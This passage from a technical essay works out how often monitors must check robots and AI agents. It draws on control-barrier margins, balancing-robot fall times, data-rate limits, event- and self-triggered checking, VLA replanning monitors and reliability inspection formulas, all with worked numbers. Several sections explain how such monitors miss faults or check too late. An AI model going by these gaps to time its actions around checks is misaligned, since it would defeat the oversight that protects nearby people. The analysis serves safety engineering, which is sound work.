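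The formula also assumes that the robot holds the command that passed the check. An AI model that issues new commands between checks breaks this assumption. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and its model switches to full acceleration just after a check, the robot covers 11 cm in the next 0.1 s and its braking distance grows from 25 to 36 cm. The monitor would then need a margin of 22 cm rather than 2 cm. If the motor controller enforced a top speed of 1 m/s, the margin would drop to 10 cm. For a monitor that checks an agent from outside, such a hard limit may help more than a faster computer.

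### When no permitted command is left

The safety condition only helps if the machine has a command that satisfies it. At the edge of the safe region, the second-derivative condition requires h to fall at a rate of at least ½TM, which is harder to achieve when the interval T is longer. Suppose that in every safe state some command achieves ḣ + Γh ≤ −m, where Γ and m are positive constants. Breeden and colleagues prove that a command satisfying the safety condition then always exists if T is no longer than the smaller of γ/Γ and 2m/M. If a machine can always retreat from the edge at m = 0.2 m/s and M is 4 m/s², 2m/M is 0.1 s.

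The warehouse robot does not meet that requirement, because braking at exactly 2 m/s² only keeps h constant. The designer could calculate h with a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², so that the real brakes can lower h while the robot is moving.

When Liu and colleagues corrected their controller for the time between updates, it kept the robot out of the obstacle, but at some point in every run shown, no command satisfied all its constraints. The safety constraint was too strict in some runs, and the deadline for reaching the target was too strict in others. They then let the controller reduce the clearance required at the next update, though never below zero. With that change, the robot reached the target safely from every starting direction they tested.

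Singletary and colleagues instead use a controller that accepts a command only if the machine could still reach a small safe region afterwards by following a fixed backup plan. If no command passes this test, the machine carries out the plan. For the warehouse robot, the plan could be to brake to a standstill while keeping the crate supported.

M may be hard to calculate for a complicated machine. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler rule in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*. The controller predicts the state at the next check and requires some clearance there. That clearance must be at least the state's maximum rate of change, times T, times the safety measure's sensitivity to changes in state. If the measure is the distance to an obstacle and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, a 0.1 s interval requires 10 cm of clearance. The robot can never be more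 than 10 cm from the predicted position during that interval, so it stays clear throughout. The rule depends on an accurate prediction, and the required clearance shrinks only in proportion to T.

### Machines that fall over

A wheeled robot on a level floor stays put when its motors stop. A balancing robot does not, and the further it leans, the faster it falls. The standard simplified model treats it as an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at a constant height above the ground. If c is the horizontal position of the mass and z is the point on the ground where the robot's weight presses, then

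c̈ = ω²(c − z), with ω = √(g/height).

For a height of 0.9 m, ω is √(9.81/0.9), or 3.3 per second.

A lean can be harmless if the robot is already swinging back upright, so position alone does not show whether it is falling. *Koopman DCM* (2026) combines position and speed into the divergent component of motion, ξ = c + ċ/ω. *Phase-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Walking Stabilization* (2025) gives its rate of growth, which in the same symbols is

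ξ̇ = ω(ξ − z).

If the robot keeps its weight at z = 0, a deviation ξ₀ grows to ξ₀e^(ωt). The time to reach a limit is therefore

t = ln(limit/ξ₀)/ω.

A deviation of 1 cm reaches 10 cm in 2.3/3.3, or about 0.7 s, and doubles every 0.21 s along the way.

Suppose the robot's feet let it shift z by at most 10 cm in either direction. Once ξ passes 10 cm, it keeps growing wherever the robot puts its weight, and the robot has to take a step or fall. If a fault starts with a 1 cm deviation, the available time is 0.7 s. A robot that needs 0.3 s to respond must therefore check less than 0.4 s apart. If the fault starts with a 2 cm deviation, the available time is only 0.49 s, and the checks must be less than 0.19 s apart.

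Each halving of the smallest deviation that the monitor can detect gives it another 0.21 s, so a sensor ten times as precise adds only 0.7 s.

Smaller machines fall faster. *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) describes an 18 cm sheet of plywood balanced by two propellers. Its deviations from upright grew at a rate of 7.32 per second, or tenfold in 0.31 s. *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* (Morasso, Nomura and colleagues, 2019) gives about 32 cm as the shortest stick that even trained people can balance on a finger, with a sensory delay of about 230 ms. If all the stick's mass were at its tip, a deviation would grow 3.6-fold during that delay. A person therefore reacts too slowly to monitor a small balancing robot well.

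### How much information each check has to supply

Because deviations grow, a controller also needs information at some minimum rate. Between readings, a small uncertainty about the machine's lean grows at the same rate as the lean itself. The data-rate theorem, as Khojasteh and colleagues present it, requires information to reach the controller at least as fast as the machine's instability creates uncertainty. For a machine with one unstable direction, this rate is ω/ln 2 bits per second. The plywood pendulum needs 10.56 bits per second and the 0.9 m robot about 4.8.

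Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give a version for regular sampling and credit it to Nair and Evans. The bits per interval have to exceed

log₂|η₁| + log₂|η₂| + …,

where each η is the factor by which one unstable deviation grows during the interval. With checks every 0.5 s, the 0.9 m robot's deviation grows 5.2 times, so each check has to supply more than 2.4 bits.

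A camera image contains far more than that, but a monitor may reduce the image to one of two verdicts, such as "leaning left" or "leaning right". Such a verdict supplies one bit and at best halves the uncertainty. The uncertainty doubles every 0.21 s, so a robot balancing on these verdicts alone would need them less than 0.21 s apart. Most balancing robots have their own fast controller, and the monitor only has to catch its failures. The minimum rate then applies to that controller, unless the monitor has to take over the balancing.

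A machine can meet the minimum rate and still be unsafe. By the theorem, the 0.9 m robot could go up to 2.1 s between checks if each check supplied ten bits. But a deviation grows about a thousandfold in that time, so keeping the robot within 10 cm would require knowing its state to about 0.1 mm after each check. Even a light touch between checks could push it past that limit.

Disturbances make the required rate higher in practice. Gupta and Murray, in *Networked Control with Digital Noiseless Channels*, outline the proof of the theorem, which tracks how instability enlarges the range of possible states and each message reduces it. They also give a lower bound on the error that remains. For one unstable direction and disturbances of up to w per interval in either direction, the largest deviation in the long run is at least

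w/(1 − 2^−(R − H)).

In this formula only, R is the number of bits per interval and H is the minimum from the theorem. If w is 1 cm and the controller receives one bit more than the minimum, the bound is 2 cm. If it receives only a tenth of a bit more than the minimum, the bound is 15 cm, which is more than the robot's feet can correct.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested how delay affected their pendulum. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's error reached a threshold, so the timing of a message also carried information. With delays of up to 6 ms, one-bit messages were enough, and their contents came to 8.66 bits per second, below the 10.56 that messages sent at regular intervals would need. With delays of up to 15 ms, each message needed seven bits and the sensor sent them more often, because the pendulum had moved further by the time a reading arrived, which made the reading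 less useful.

### Models, limits and sensors

All these margins depend on a correct model of the machine. If M is really 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the warehouse robot needs a margin of 4 cm at a sampling interval of 0.1 s and 4 m at 1 s. An engineer can allow for some uncertainty in advance. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025), for example, extends zero-order barrier functions, the type Tan and colleagues use, to a crane with uncertain dynamics. This covers only errors within the assumed range, and a crane with a fraying cable may well be outside it.

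The commands and speeds also need limits, since M may otherwise be infinite. In their second simulation, Breeden and colleagues had to cap a spacecraft's turning speed for this reason. When a neural network controls the robot, the motor controller should enforce the limits so they hold whatever the network outputs. When several robots share a floor, the margin must cover the motion of all of them. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) derives a bound on the worst error over an interval for groups of cooperating machines.

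Finally, the basic formulas treat each sensor reading as exact. Singletary and colleagues instead test every state consistent with the reading. Their method stays practical if two nearly identical states stay close under the same commands. An unstable machine such as a Segway lacks this property, so they first stabilise it with a feedback loop.

A 5 cm sensor error in the warehouse robot's distance to the pallet adds 5 cm to the margin. Sampling every 0.1 s adds only 2 cm. Checking twice as often would reduce the margin by 1.5 cm, and a better sensor could reduce it by more.

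## Changing the interval as the danger changes

A fixed interval has to be short enough for the most dangerous moment of the shift, however rare that moment is. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot needs a check every 0.065 s if a person might walk into its 2 m sensor range, but only every 1.45 s if it can meet only pallets. A fixed interval for the whole shift must therefore be 0.065 s, which means the monitor makes about 22 times as many checks as necessary while the aisle contains only pallets.

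Two other rules let the interval vary. In event-triggered checking, a simple measurement runs all the time and triggers a full check when it crosses a threshold. For example, a load cell in the robot's gripper could weigh the crate 100 times a second and trigger a camera check when the weight shifts. In self-triggered checking, each check also sets the time of the next one. The monitor calculates how soon the robot could become unsafe and observes nothing until then.

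Event-triggered rules seldom need a model of the machine because they respond to measurements, as Tiberi and Johansson (2015) explain in *On the robustness of self-triggered sampling of nonlinear control systems*. Self-triggered rules generally need an accurate model, but the sensors can stay off between checks. Engineers can also schedule self-triggered checks in advance, according to *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018), whereas an event-triggered check may need the computer at any moment. If a passing lorry shakes the floor, twenty load cells may trigger checks on the same computer at once, and the time the last robot spends in the queue adds to its response time.

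### Working out when the next check is due

Suppose a ceiling camera shows the monitor 10 m of aisle, and the nearest person is D metres from the robot. The robot and a walking person approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s, and together they cover 1.83 m during the robot's response. The next check must therefore come within

T = (D − 1.83)/2.6 seconds.

That gives an interval of 3.1 s for a person 10 m away, 1.2 s at 5 m and 0.065 s at 2 m. If the camera shows nobody, the interval still has to be short enough for someone standing just outside the picture. For the same reason, the rule would not reduce the number of checks with the robot's own 2 m sensor.

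*Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea from distances to whole tasks. In its example, a factory robot has to reach a charging station within ten minutes without hitting any conveyors. At one point on its route, the robot could hit a conveyor within two minutes. At another, it is more than two minutes away from any conveyor, so the monitor can switch its sensors off for at least that long.

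They write the task in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with time limits. They use "always" for staying clear of the conveyors throughout the ten minutes and "eventually" for reaching the charger within that time. The monitor reports a violation as soon as no sequence of permitted commands could complete the task. A robot that is too far from the charger to arrive in time has therefore failed before its ten minutes are up.

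At each check, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It observes the robot's state and tests whether the robot can still complete the task. If not, it raises an alarm and stops.
2. Otherwise, it calculates every state the robot could reach one time step later under any permitted command.
3. It tests whether the robot could still complete the task from every one of those states.
4. If so, it repeats the calculation for the following time step, and so on.
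5. At the first step where the answer could be no, it schedules the next check. If it reaches a preset maximum first, it schedules the check for then.

The tests in steps 1 and 3 are simple comparisons because a computer works out in advance which states at each moment still allow the task to be completed.

Some tasks also require the robot to visit a place, such as a shelf. The robot might go there and leave while the sensors are off, and its position at the next check would not show whether it had been there. For these tasks, the monitor picks the latest time step, up to the one found above, at which a new observation will be enough to tell what the robot has done so far.

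Suppose a robot moves at most 1 m per one-second step and stands 5 m from a conveyor. It could first touch the conveyor at step 5, so the next check is at step 5. Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor gives the correct verdict at each check, but by then the robot may already have hit the conveyor. To prevent a collision, the engineer has to schedule the check early enough for the robot to stop. If this robot needs 0.55 m to stop, like the warehouse robot, the check should come at step 4, when at least 1 m remains.

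In one of their simulations, a spacecraft approached another while avoiding a patch of debris. The approach took 40 half-minute steps, and the monitor made 16 observations, 60% fewer than if it had checked at every step. At step 18, the calculation showed that the spacecraft might reach the debris by step 20, so the monitor waited only two steps. In the other simulation, which followed a drone's altitude, the monitor once waited eight steps, from 27 to 35, and checked more often as the drone came close to failing its task.

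These savings come from individual simulated flights in which the monitor had the correct equations of motion. For nonlinear machines, the monitor also had to overestimate the set of reachable states because the exact set is hard to compute, which is safe but leads to earlier checks. The logic also cannot express rules that nest one time limit inside another, such as "whenever the robot picks up a crate, it must put it down within a minute". *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) handles such rules, but its monitor observes the machine at every step.

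A robot can also learn when to look again. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a robot always carries out the same number of movements from each action chunk before consulting its model, it ignores what the task requires and may carry out a delicate stage using an old plan. They train a VLA model to choose how many movements of each chunk to carry out, rewarding it for completing the task and for using few model calls. This reward does not guarantee that the robot looks again before it could hit someone.

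### Letting a mismatch trigger a new plan

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an event-triggered rule to interrupt action chunks. The robot's VLA model issues chunks of 50 movements, each of which takes 5 s to carry out at 10 Hz. During each chunk, a second neural network, called a world model, predicts what the cameras should record next if the movements work as intended. A monitor compares each prediction with the new image and combines the mismatches from the last 32 steps into a risk score, because a brief mismatch may only mean that the arm blocked the camera's view.

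If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor calls the VLA model for new movements. The call takes about 0.3 s, and the robot continues its old movements in the meantime. In the paper's illustration, an object slips in the gripper at step 15. Without the monitor, the VLA model receives no new image until step 50, which is 3.5 s after the slip. With the monitor, the alarm comes at step 20 and the new movements start at step 23, 0.8 s after the slip.

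The researchers tested this on 50 simulated household tasks. The fairest comparison is with a robot that replans at a fixed interval and makes about as many model calls:

| When the robot calls its VLA model | Task success | Calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of each 5 s chunk | 23.1% | 7.8 |
| Every 3.9 s | 27.6% | 10.1 |
| When the risk score triggers a call | 31.5% | 10.0 |
| The same, with larger corrections for larger mismatches | 34.1% | 10.0 |
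| The full system, which also remembers completed steps | 36.1% | 10.2 |

Better timing accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the improvement over periodic replanning, and better corrections and memory account for the other 4.6. The system calls the large model less often, but its world model still processes every image, ten times a second.

This table is hard to reconcile with another count in the paper, in which the full system replaced movements in only 4.8% of 1,500 episodes of the same test tasks, an average of 0.06 times per episode. Replacements that rare could hardly produce 2.4 extra calls per episode, or a gain as large as the table shows. A separate comparison on 606 task set-ups favours triggered replanning. The full system succeeded in 68.9% of runs with 0.44 replacements per episode, while periodic replanning succeeded in 64.8% with 2.3 replacements per episode. The evidence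 that triggered replanning helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

Liu and colleagues also measured whether alarms came in time. They disturbed simulated runs by pushing objects or the robot, shifting its joints, or moving things it was about to use. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the disturbance and early enough for the robot to start new movements while a repair could still work. They set every version of the monitor to interrupt about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded without interruption. The full monitor gave a timely alarm in 77.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed. A version that predicted the next image without data on the robot's movements did so in 48.6%, and one trained on movements that did not match the images did so in 37.9%.

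The difference is plausible, because a robot's own movements change what its cameras record. With data showing that the gripper should be carrying a cup, a monitor can treat the cup's motion across the image as normal and a cup that stays behind as a fault.

The VLA model's own uncertainty was a weaker signal. The best version, calculated when the model issued each chunk, gave timely alarms in 68.6% of cases. Recalculating it for every new image raised this to 73.1%, but took 382 extra evaluations of the large model per episode. In undisturbed runs, nearly half of failures occurred when the VLA model was confident and the world model indicated high risk.

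Even so, the full monitor missed more than a fifth of the cases or caught them too late. Timely alarms for a type of disturbance fell by 7 to 10 points when that type was left out of the monitor's training. In the disturbed episodes, the robot completed 47.6% of tasks when new movements took 0.3 s to arrive, but only 31.4% when they took 1 s. It completed 34.0% when it ignored the alarm until the chunk ended, so interrupting slowly may be no better than not interrupting at all.

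### Different rules for long and short movements

In *RoboMATCH*, software tests for anomalies before each physical step, and the effect of those tests depends on the length of the movement. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, plans the robot's movements directly and takes about 28 s per response. It usually issues at least 25 control steps at a time for travel through free space, but it issues at most 10 for gripping, aligning and recovering from errors.

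During a long movement, any broken condition stops the robot at once. A missing measurement also stops it, so the software does not treat a lost camera view as normal operation. During a short movement, the software only records broken conditions, and the model reviews them when the movement ends. Contact causes brief, meaningless disturbances, and stopping for each one would add another 28 s.

In one run, a bottle slipped more than 25 mm in the robot's gripper during a planned 40-step movement. The monitoring software stopped the robot after 21 steps, and the model switched to short corrections. Across five runs of that task, the software cut short 41 of 155 long movements.

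Over six simulated tasks, the new system raised the average score from 0.338 to 0.683 and made 24.6% fewer model calls than a baseline that used the same model directly and consulted it every five steps. The new system also had better planning and depth measurements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. A separate test on two of the tasks does. Adding monitoring raised the score from 0.415 to 0.545 and the number of calls from 86 to 108 per episode. Monitoring improved the results by adding calls at useful moments, while the lower total in the six-task comparison came from planning longer movements.

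Holding back the alarm during contact is reasonable when a robot handles bottles and blocks, but it would be a poor rule near people. At 20 steps a second, ten steps last half a second, during which a gripper could keep closing on a finger. A local test takes 0.28 s on average, so the robot can stop fairly quickly, but it must then stay in a safe state for about half a minute while the model plans a correction.

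### How a variable interval fails

A self-triggered monitor with a wrong model can wait too long without any sign of a problem. Tiberi and Johansson simulated a rotating body whose controller and monitor used a value of 1 for a parameter whose true value was 8. The controller still worked well with event-triggered updates, because the rule responded to the body's measured motion, but self-triggered updates came at the wrong times and control deteriorated.

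Their remedy includes the uncertainty in the calculation. In its simplest form, the next interval is

T = (1/L) ln(1 + δ/(M₁|x| + M₂w)).

Here |x| is how far the machine is from its target state, δ is the change the controller tolerates between checks and w is the strongest expected disturbance. M₁ and M₂ limit how far the machine can stray. L measures how strongly an outdated reading affects its motion, at the worst value of any uncertain parameter.

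Suppose L is 2 per second, δ is 0.1 m, M₁ is 1 and M₂w is 0.05 m. The interval is 0.55 s at the target and 0.045 s at a distance of 1 m. If a heavier load raises L to 4 per second, the interval at the target should fall to 0.27 s. Without the disturbance term, the interval would grow without limit as the machine approached its target, and a push could go unnoticed for a very long time.

Event-triggered checking fails when the signal does not respond to the fault. The load cell in the warehouse robot's gripper can detect a falling crate but not a pallet in the aisle. *RoboMATCH* reports a real case in which a cardboard box shifted as an empty gripper withdrew from it. The active conditions covered the distance between the fingers and the box and the height of a shoe, but not the box's position, so the gripper completed the movement. The model detected the shift only in the next set of images.

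The risk is greater if the planner waits for a failure report. In *ChunkAct* (2026), a robot works through several stages by itself and returns control to its planner only when a stage fails. This avoids many unnecessary calls to the planner, but if no stage's test detects a fault, the robot may carry on until the damage makes a later stage fail.

Some rules also ignore alarms for a while, so that a noisy signal does not trigger constant checks. CheckVLA's monitor cannot trigger again for 0.8 s after new movements start. If the object slips again just after a correction, the rest of that period and the response must together fit within the hazard onset time.

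### Setting a maximum silent time

The usual remedy is a maximum silent time, after which a full check runs whatever the signal or calculation shows. Wang and colleagues build one into their monitor. An event-triggered system needs one too. If the load cell never triggers a camera check, the camera should still check for pallets at least every 1.45 s. The full check should not depend on the same signal or model. In CheckVLA, the end of a chunk limits the wait for a new plan to 5 s, but the robot then queries the same VLA model.

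The maximum interval has to satisfy the timing condition T + R < H for the fastest fault that the signal or the calculation might miss. A longer maximum also reduces control quality. For one class of self-triggered controllers, *Stability Analysis of Infinite-dimensional Event-triggered and Self-triggered Control Systems with Lipschitz Perturbations* (2019) shows that raising the maximum lowers the rate at which the system is guaranteed to settle.

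The maximum interval helps when a person moves faster than the monitor assumes. Suppose the ceiling camera detects someone 10 m from the warehouse robot. If the monitor assumes walking speed, the next check is due in 3.1 s. But if the person runs towards the robot at 3 m/s, they meet after 2.5 s, so the maximum must be shorter than that to force a check before they meet.

With a maximum silent time of 0.5 s, the next check finds the person 8 m away. At walking speed, the distance could not have fallen below 8.7 m, which is evidence that the walking-speed assumption is wrong, so the monitor should stop the robot at once. The robot and the runner cover 2.95 m during the response, well under the 8 m between them. A monitor that only recalculated the interval from the new distance, still assuming a walking person, would not act on this evidence. With this maximum, an empty aisle still needs only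 about an eighth as many checks as with the fixed 0.065 s interval.

The maximum interval gives less protection at short range. If the person starts running from 4 m away just after a check, they are only 2 m away at the next one, and the robot cannot stop in time. The maximum would have to be 0.26 s to prevent this. If the person starts from less than 2.95 m away, no interval is short enough, and the robot must already be moving more slowly.

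## Finding the interval that costs least

The timing condition T + R < H sets an upper limit on the checking interval, and the engineer can look below that limit for the interval that costs least. Reliability engineers had worked out how to find it by the 1960s. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives standby generators and stored missiles as typical uses of the method. The formulas in recent papers on AI agents are nearly the same.

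### Failures that stay hidden until a check

Suppose the warehouse robot's label scanner sometimes starts to misread labels. The robot keeps working but puts crates on the wrong shelves, and nobody notices until the next check. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the standard model of this situation in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) lists its assumptions: only a check reveals a failure, a check takes no time and never misses a failure, and checking does not wear out the equipment. Each check costs c, and each hour between a failure and its detection costs D.

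Let failures start at random at a rate of λ per hour. Checks every T hours cost c/T per hour. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 and costs DT/2. As long as failures are rare, the total cost per hour is about

c/T + λDT/2.

A longer interval lowers the cost of checking and raises the cost of hidden failures. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

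T = √(2c/(λD)).

If a check costs $1, the scanner fails once every 50 hours on average (λ = 0.02 per hour) and each hour of misplaced crates costs $100, the best interval is √(2/(0.02 × 100)), or one hour:

| Interval (h) | Checks ($ per hour) | Hidden failures ($ per hour) | Total ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
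| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25% to the cost, and one that is 20% too long or too short adds less than 3%. Exceeding a safety limit by 20% matters much more, because a robot that checks that late may already have hit someone.

Baker's *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (1990) found a similarly flat optimum for a machine that earns $1,000 a day, fails on average once every 100 days and costs $100 to inspect. Inspecting every 4.66 days gives the highest profit, $906 a day. Profit is $845 a day with daily inspections and $894 with inspections every ten days.

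In Baker's model, the best interval also gets longer if repairs cost more, because a repaired machine earns money again but will eventually need another repair. The effect is usually small. Based on Baker's table, the best interval would be 4.54 days if repairs were free and 4.66 days if they cost $5,000 each.

The square root is an approximation. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan minimised the total cost up to the detection of a failure, and for a constant failure rate the exact condition in *Inspection Policies* is

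e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/D.

For the scanner, this shortens the interval by 12 seconds. The approximation gets worse as the interval grows relative to the time between failures. *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (Kamins, 1960) uses algebraic formulas to find the best ratio of readiness to cost, and Baker criticises the approximation behind them for this reason. If a check costs more than about 26.5% of what Baker's machine earns between failures, the best interval is longer than the average time to failure.

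The formula also changes with what a failure costs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers software agents that must redo all their work since the last check if it contains an error. The loss then covers the whole interval instead of half, so the 2 under the square root disappears. If the robot had to reshelve every crate since the last check at the same $100 an hour, its best interval would be 42 minutes. The paper counts intervals in steps, but the reasoning is the same.

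It also points out that the square-root formula applies only if a check has some fixed cost. If an employee reviews video of the robot and the cost depends only on the length of the recording, waiting saves nothing, so the employee may as well review it continuously. The fixed cost of a human check includes the interruption. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) notes that reliability models count only money, but the burden on the user also matters when a person has to confirm an agent's work.

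For agents that get worse gradually instead of failing at one moment, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) derives an interval of √(2c/(κq)), where q is the rate of drift and κ is the weight given to the resulting loss. It also proves that evaluation has no value if its results cannot affect repairs. For example, testing the scanner every night wastes money if nobody can recalibrate it until the annual service.

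### Failure rates that change

An old scanner fails more often than a new one, so a fixed interval checks it too often at first and too rarely later. Keller's solution in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* is a density of checks, n(t), which is the number of checks per hour at age t. If h(t) is the failure rate at that age, the best density is

n(t) = √(D h(t)/(2c)),

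and the next check is due after about 1/n(t) hours. With a constant failure rate, this is the same square root as before. If the scanner's failure rate rises from 0.02 to 0.08 per hour, the density rises from one check an hour to two.

*Inspection Policies* compares Keller's method with the exact schedule for equipment whose failure rate grows in proportion to its age. In its example, a check costs as much as ten hours of hidden failure (taking the hour as the unit of time). Keller's method puts the first two checks at 178 and 282 hours, and the interval shrinks to 50 hours by the fourteenth check. The exact schedule starts with checks at 206 and 308 hours, and its interval shrinks to 47 hours. Such differences hardly affect the cost. Kaio and Osaki tested a version of Keller's method on another example and found that it cost less than 0.5% more than the best schedule, so they recommend whichever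 method is easiest to use. For cases where the failure probability is unknown, Keller offers a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible.

For AI agents, even the general shape of h(t) is uncertain. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. He has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If so, Keller's formula would put more checks near the start of a task. But the 2026 paper argues that data pooled from many tasks cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a falling failure rate.

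Suppose half of a robot's jobs involve fragile goods and fail at a rate of 0.1 per hour, while the other half fail at 0.01. The average rate starts at 0.055. After 20 hours, most of the fragile jobs have failed, and the average rate among the remaining jobs has fallen to 0.023, although no job has become safer. At the scanner's costs, an operator using that average would check every 56 minutes. An operator who can tell the jobs apart should instead check fragile ones every 27 minutes and the others every 85 minutes throughout.

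### Devices that wait for an emergency

Some equipment is needed only when something else goes wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot has a bumper switch that cuts power to its wheels on contact. A broken switch causes no losses until the robot hits someone and fails to stop. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective device does not work when needed.

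If the switch works at a test, the probability that it has failed by time t afterwards is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt while that number is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so on average

PFD = λT/2.

A switch that fails once in 20 years on average has a PFD of 2.5% if someone tests it every year and 0.2% if someone tests it every month. An engineer can also use the formula to find the test interval that meets a target PFD. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives the example of a safety system with 1.6 dangerous failures per million hours. If it is tested every year, it has a PFD of 0.7% and qualifies for safety integrity level 2, which requires less than 1%. If it is tested every two years, its PFD is 1.4% and it qualifies only for level 1.

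These figures assume that the test finds every dangerous failure. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, describes a shut-off valve that fails 0.016 times a year and gets a full test every four years. Its PFD is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which detects a stuck valve but not one that closes incompletely, lowers the PFD to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because the failures they miss can go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

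The formula also assumes that emergencies are much rarer than tests. If the robot bumps into something every week and you test the switch once a year, a collision will probably reveal that the switch is broken before a test does.

### Faults that give a warning

Many faults can be detected before they do any harm. Christer introduced the delay-time model for these faults in 1976, in work on building maintenance. Wang explains in *Delay Time Modelling* that the delay time runs from the moment a check could first detect a fault until the failure. A check in that period can prevent the failure, whereas checks in the Barlow, Hunter and Proschan model only find failures that have already happened.

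The length of the warning depends on who is checking. In Wang's example, the bracket on a car's exhaust is rusting. The driver gets almost no warning before the exhaust falls off, but a mechanic who looks under the car might get weeks. For a robot, the delay time is the part of the hazard onset time during which its monitor can detect the fault.

Suppose a fault starts at a random moment between two checks, with a time y left until the next one. The monitor misses it if the warning period is shorter than y. If warning periods follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, that happens with probability 1 − e^(−y/μ). Averaging over all values of y from 0 to T gives the share of faults missed:

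1 − (μ/T)(1 − e^(−T/μ)).

The monitor misses 9% of faults when the interval is a fifth of the mean warning period, 37% when it equals the mean, and 80% when it is five times the mean.

As with onset times, relying on the mean alone can lead to the wrong interval. If every fault gave exactly two hours' warning, checks just under two hours apart would catch all of them. If warning periods were exponentially distributed with a mean of two hours, the same checks would miss more than a third. Wang criticises a common maintenance method, Reliability Centred Maintenance, for treating the warning period as constant.

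For short intervals, the share missed is about T/(2μ). If each missed fault does harm that costs F, the total cost per hour is

c/T + λFT/(2μ),

and the cheapest interval is

T = √(2μc/(λF)).

This is the formula for hidden failures with D replaced by F/μ, as if the cost of the harm were spread evenly over the mean warning period.

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm starts to work loose once every 50 hours on average. If nobody tightens it, the robot drops its load about two hours later, which costs $10,000. If each check costs $1, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 1/(0.02 × 10,000)) = 0.14 hours, or about 8.5 minutes. Checks then cost $7.07 an hour, and dropped loads cost about the same. The monitor misses about 3.5% of the faults, so a load falls roughly once every 1,450 hours instead of once every 50.

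Some faults also do damage during the warning period, as a leaking pipe does before it bursts. In *Insight into cost of defective state using delay-time concept*, Santos and Cavalcante (2018) added the cost of this damage to a numerical example. At the highest linear rate they tried, it raised the total cost by 16% but shortened the best interval by only 1.6%. The robot example shows why the interval can change so little. The potential $10,000 loss already counts as $5,000 per hour of warning, so another $100 an hour makes little difference.

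Sometimes the number of checks is fixed, as when an employee can make only four rounds in a shift. Cerone (1990), in *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model*, asked when to make them so that a part is most likely to be working at a given time. In one example, a single check raises that chance from 40% to 51%, and four checks raise it to 69%. Making the single check halfway through instead of at the best moment lowers the chance by only 0.6 percentage points.

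A check can also cost more than it could save. At any moment, the expected number of faults in their warning period is at most λμ, so a single check prevents at most λμF of harm on average. For the loose arm, that limit is $400, compared with $1 for a check. If the arm gave only two seconds' warning on average, the limit would be 11 cents, and never checking would cost least.

That means a $1 check is the wrong protection against such a fast fault, not that the arm should be left unwatched. If a program costs a hundredth of a cent per check, it would be economical to run it about every 0.1 s. Even so, if the robot needs 0.8 s to reach a safe state, a third of the faults would do harm before it got there, so a better bolt would help more than these checks.

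### What a faster agent needs

The square root has practical consequences for an agent that makes more mistakes or works faster. For the loose arm, with one change at a time:

| Change | Best interval (min) | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Faults start twice as often | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| The robot does everything twice as fast | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Harm costs 100 times as much | 0.85 | 70.7 |
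| One check covers 20 such robots | 1.9 | 31.6 |

If only the error rate doubles, the number of checks rises by a factor of √2, or 41%. Similarly, when Baker's machine fails twice as often, the best interval falls from 4.66 to 3.41 days, which means 37% more inspections.

When the robot does everything twice as fast, it makes twice as many mistakes per hour and each one turns into harm in half the time. So λ doubles, μ halves and the number of checks per hour has to double. An operator who budgets for only 41% more checks to account for the doubled error rate will check too rarely if the warning periods have also shrunk. The cost per hour doubles too, but the cost per job stays the same because the robot finishes each job in half the time. For a robot working ten times as fast, the best interval would be 51 seconds, which is impractical for a human monitor with other duties.

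The safety limit can shrink even faster, because moving faster doesn't make the agent's brakes stronger or its computer quicker. For the warehouse robot and the pallet, doubling the speed cut the limit to about a seventh of its previous value. An interval that cost least and was safe at the old speed may therefore be unsafe at the new one.

Sharing a monitor lowers the total cost. If checking one camera image costs $1 and covers 20 robots, their combined fault rate is 20 times that of one robot, but the number of checks rises only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Checks and dropped loads together would cost $283 an hour if each robot were checked separately, and $63 with the shared camera.

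### When nobody knows the failure rate

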